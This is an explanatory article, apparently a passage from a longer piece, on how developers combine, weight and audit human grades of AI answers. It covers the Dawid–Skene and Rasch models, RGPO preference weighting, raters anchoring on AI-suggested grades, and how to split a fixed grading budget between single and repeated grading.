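The method reverses the majority verdict on 11 answers. It gives A the most weight because A agrees with each of B and C on 68% of answers, while B and C agree with each other on only 58%. The full version gives each rater a confusion matrix, a table of how often the rater gives each verdict for each true verdict, so it can identify a rater who seldom rejects good answers but often accepts bad ones.

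### When the minority is right

The calculation assumes that raters' errors are independent. If several raters make the same mistake, the method treats their agreement as a sign of accuracy.

Suppose five people check 100 answers about medicines, of which 60 are correct, 30 have an obvious error and 10 have a subtle one. Three general raters catch the obvious errors but miss all the subtle ones, while two specialists catch every error. A majority vote accepts the 10 answers with subtle errors by three votes to two. Starting from that vote, the Dawid–Skene method estimates that the general raters are perfect and that the specialists wrongly reject 10 of 70 good answers. The votes show a narrow split on those 10 answers, but the method's output labels them correct with near certainty.

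Items with known answers can prevent this if some contain subtle errors, since the general raters would get those wrong. Without such evidence, no method of combining the votes can show that the two specialists are right. When raters disagree about taste, it is a mistake to call the minority unreliable, even if the method has counted the votes correctly, for the reasons Zhang and colleagues give for preserving disagreement.

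### Correcting for severity

Exam boards often use the many-facet Rasch model, which estimates how harsh each rater is along with how good each answer is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish apply it to AI answers. For a score of k on a scale, the model is

log(probability of k / probability of k − 1) = quality of the answer − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for k

The threshold reflects how readily a rater moves from one score to the next. On a yes-or-no question, with difficulty and threshold set to zero, an answer of quality 1 has a 50% chance of passing with a rater of severity 1 and an 88% chance with a lenient rater of severity −1. The thresholds can also reveal a habit of avoiding both ends of the scale, called centrality.

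The model can separate a harsh rater from a weak batch of answers only if raters' batches overlap. If two groups of raters grade separate sets of answers, a difference in their average scores could come from harsher raters or weaker answers. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish recommend three to five raters per item and overlap between raters.

They tested the model on 6,312 ratings of news summaries from Stiennon and colleagues' project at OpenAI. Fifteen raters had scored summaries from 19 sources, including people and several AI models. One rater was severe and also gave middle scores unusually often. By average raw score, the best AI model was one trained on human-written summaries. After the correction, two models trained with RLHF ranked highest, ahead of the human-written summaries.

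The new ranking is doubtful for two reasons. First, most raters had scored all 19 summaries of an article, so a harsh rater should have lowered every source's scores by a similar amount. Second, the researchers fitted the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint version. Each fit can have a different zero point, so comparing scores between fits is risky. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. Its most practical use may be to find raters who need more training.

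### Weighting grades during training

*Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback* (Huang, Zong and colleagues, 2026) uses the Dawid–Skene approach to prepare training data for language models. Its method, RGPO, estimates a true preference for each pair of answers and a reliability score for each rater. It drops pairs most likely to be ties and gives the remaining pairs more weight when reliable raters agree.

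The researchers trained two small models with three existing methods on MultiPref and HelpSteer2, with and without RGPO. They measured how often the models' answers beat those of a version of GPT-4 on two standard tests. RGPO improved 32 of 36 results and lowered the other four slightly. Fifteen of the improvements were statistically significant.

A typical gain was a rise in one model's win rate from 43.7% to 46.6%. Another model's win rate, adjusted for answer length, rose from 73.1% to 80.1%. Some of the largest gains came when ordinary training had made a model much worse. One model's unadjusted win rate had fallen from 31.6% to 12.3% after ordinary training on HelpSteer2. With RGPO it was 25.6%, still lower than before training.

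The weighting contributed little to these gains. In the one setting where Huang and colleagues tested the parts separately, the length-adjusted win rate was 35.6% with neither part, 35.8% with weighting alone, 37.5% with the estimated preferences alone and 38.3% with both. This is partly because their formula only mildly reduces the weight of pairs on which raters disagree. A pair that splits equally reliable raters three to two still gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous pair.

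Much of the benefit may come from dropping disputed pairs. RGPO treated 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under ordinary vote counting. When the researchers instead dropped the pairs where raters reported the least confidence, they got about half of the gain on one test and a fifth on the other.

The reliability scores average a rater's accuracy over three true verdicts: A is better, B is better, or a tie. A rater who always picks the better answer but never calls a tie would score only 0.67, close to the MultiPref average of 0.65. HelpSteer2 doesn't identify its raters, so Huang and colleagues treated each position in the list of grades as one rater, and a single score may mix several people's grades. Both tests use language models as judges, so the results don't show whether people with minority preferences would like the new models better or worse.

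### Letting AI help the raters

A language model can find evidence, point out possible errors or draft a grade for a person to correct. *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) compared grading from scratch with correcting a model's grades. TREC, the Text Retrieval Conference, is a long-running series of tests for search systems. Human judges decided whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in an AI answer.

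| | Judges worked from scratch | Judges saw GPT-4o's grade |
|---|---|---|
| Number of topics | 22 | 14 |
| Number of judgments | 6,742 | 4,165 |
| Same grade as GPT-4o | 56% | 72% |
| GPT-4o said full support, judge said none | 5.9% | 6.3% |
| GPT-4o said partial support, judge said none | 15.1% | 8.5% |

When judges could see the model's grade, they strongly disagreed with it about as often as when they could not, but small disagreements were rarer. They may have corrected their own mistakes or deferred to the model in close cases. The two conditions also used different topics, which could explain some of the difference.

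To find out who was right, another person judged 537 of the disagreements without seeing the model's grades. In the cases that the original judges had graded from scratch, this person agreed with GPT-4o 51% of the time and with the original judge 31% of the time. The original judges had sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage. But the new judge was also lenient, finding full support in half of these cases, while the original judges had most often found none. This difference in severity may partly explain the result.

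*Just Put a Human in the Loop?* provides stronger evidence of anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, because some of its raters labelled the same quotations without seeing GPT-4's suggestions. The majority vote matched 40% of the labels GPT-4 had proposed when raters worked without suggestions, and 81% to 87% when they saw them. The number of quotations labelled as describing people who based vaccine decisions on data rose from 4 to 19 with suggestions. The model's average F1 score was 0.47 when measured against the labels made without suggestions and 0.79 against those made with them.

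Giving raters a model's draft marks worked better in Riley and colleagues' translation study. The professional translators kept only about 48% of the errors the model had marked and added many more of their own. Their final marks agreed more closely with carefully reviewed human marks than marks made from scratch did. They also worked 12% faster for Chinese to English and 2% faster for English to German. They were experienced and were looking for specific errors, which probably made bad suggestions easier to reject.

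Jain and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, tested which kind of help improves fact-checking. Their AI searched the web, collected quotations and judged whether a sentence from one of Google's Gemini models was accurate. They ran it 50 times per sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. People checked the 280 sentences with the lowest confidence.

| Who decided | Accuracy on all 1,918 sentences |
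|---|---|
| One crowdworker | 75.1% |
| Majority of crowdworkers | 80.6% |
| AI alone | 87.7% |
| AI, with crowdworkers on the 280 uncertain sentences | 89.3% |
| The same, with crowdworkers shown the AI's evidence | 91.3% |

The researchers randomly varied what other crowdworkers saw on the uncertain sentences. Showing search results and quotations without a verdict raised individual accuracy from 69.3% to 73.3%. When the AI also gave its reasoning and verdict, people were more accurate where the AI was right and less accurate where it was wrong, with no significant gain overall.

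The evidence may not account for all of the last two points in the table, because the crowdworkers who saw it took part later and some had more practice. In a still later round, combining the AI with unaided crowdworkers reached 90.3%. By then, evidence no longer helped significantly, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences they used to report the results, which tends to make a method look slightly better.

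Written critiques have had mixed results. Jain and colleagues report that OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to criticise other models' answers, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform CriticGPT alone. In *DeepFact*, specialists became much more accurate after several rounds of comparing verdicts with an AI checker's evidence.

It seems safest to have raters record their own verdict before they see the AI's. *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a study of what people reveal about themselves in text, used this order to limit anchoring, and an expert then ruled on the disagreements. The model still produced correct labels that people had missed, such as "vegetarian" for someone who complained that a dish did not look vegetarian. Having raters judge first takes more of their time than having them correct the AI's drafts, but it provides independent grades for testing the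 model.

### What a fixed budget buys

Suppose a developer can collect 1,000 grades to compare two models. It could grade 1,000 items once each, or grade 800 items once and a random 100 twice, with neither rater seeing the other's verdict. The table is based on three assumptions: raters choose the new model 56.8% of the time, two raters agree on 73% of the double-graded items, and their errors are independent.

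| | 1,000 items graded once | 800 graded once and 100 graded twice |
|---|---|---|
| Items covered | 1,000 | 900 |
| Margin of error for the 56.8% | 3.1 points | 3.2 points |
| Agreement between raters | Unknown | 73%, give or take 9 points |
| Accuracy of one rater | Unknown | 77% to 90% |
| True win rate after correcting for random error | Unknown | Roughly 55% to 65% |

Both plans show that raters prefer the new model. If that is all the developer needs to know, the first is slightly better, in line with Dorner and Hardt's theorem. The second is almost as precise and also shows how noisy the grades are. It gives the developer about 27 disagreements to read, which could reveal an ambiguous question or a vague instruction.

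Some real projects devote more of their grading to repeats. In its main round, *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* collected three grades for each of 950 items and one for each of another 3,800. The same 6,650 grades could have covered 40% more items with one grade per item. Thakur and colleagues faced a similar choice and had judges check only the first citation in each sentence so that they could cover more topics.

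Neither plan reveals errors that all raters share. To find them, the developer could pay a specialist to check, against reliable sources, the roughly 73 items on which both raters agreed. Checking only the 27 disagreements would cost less but would miss these errors. Even if the specialist found no mistakes in the 73, the true rate of shared errors could be as high as about 4%.
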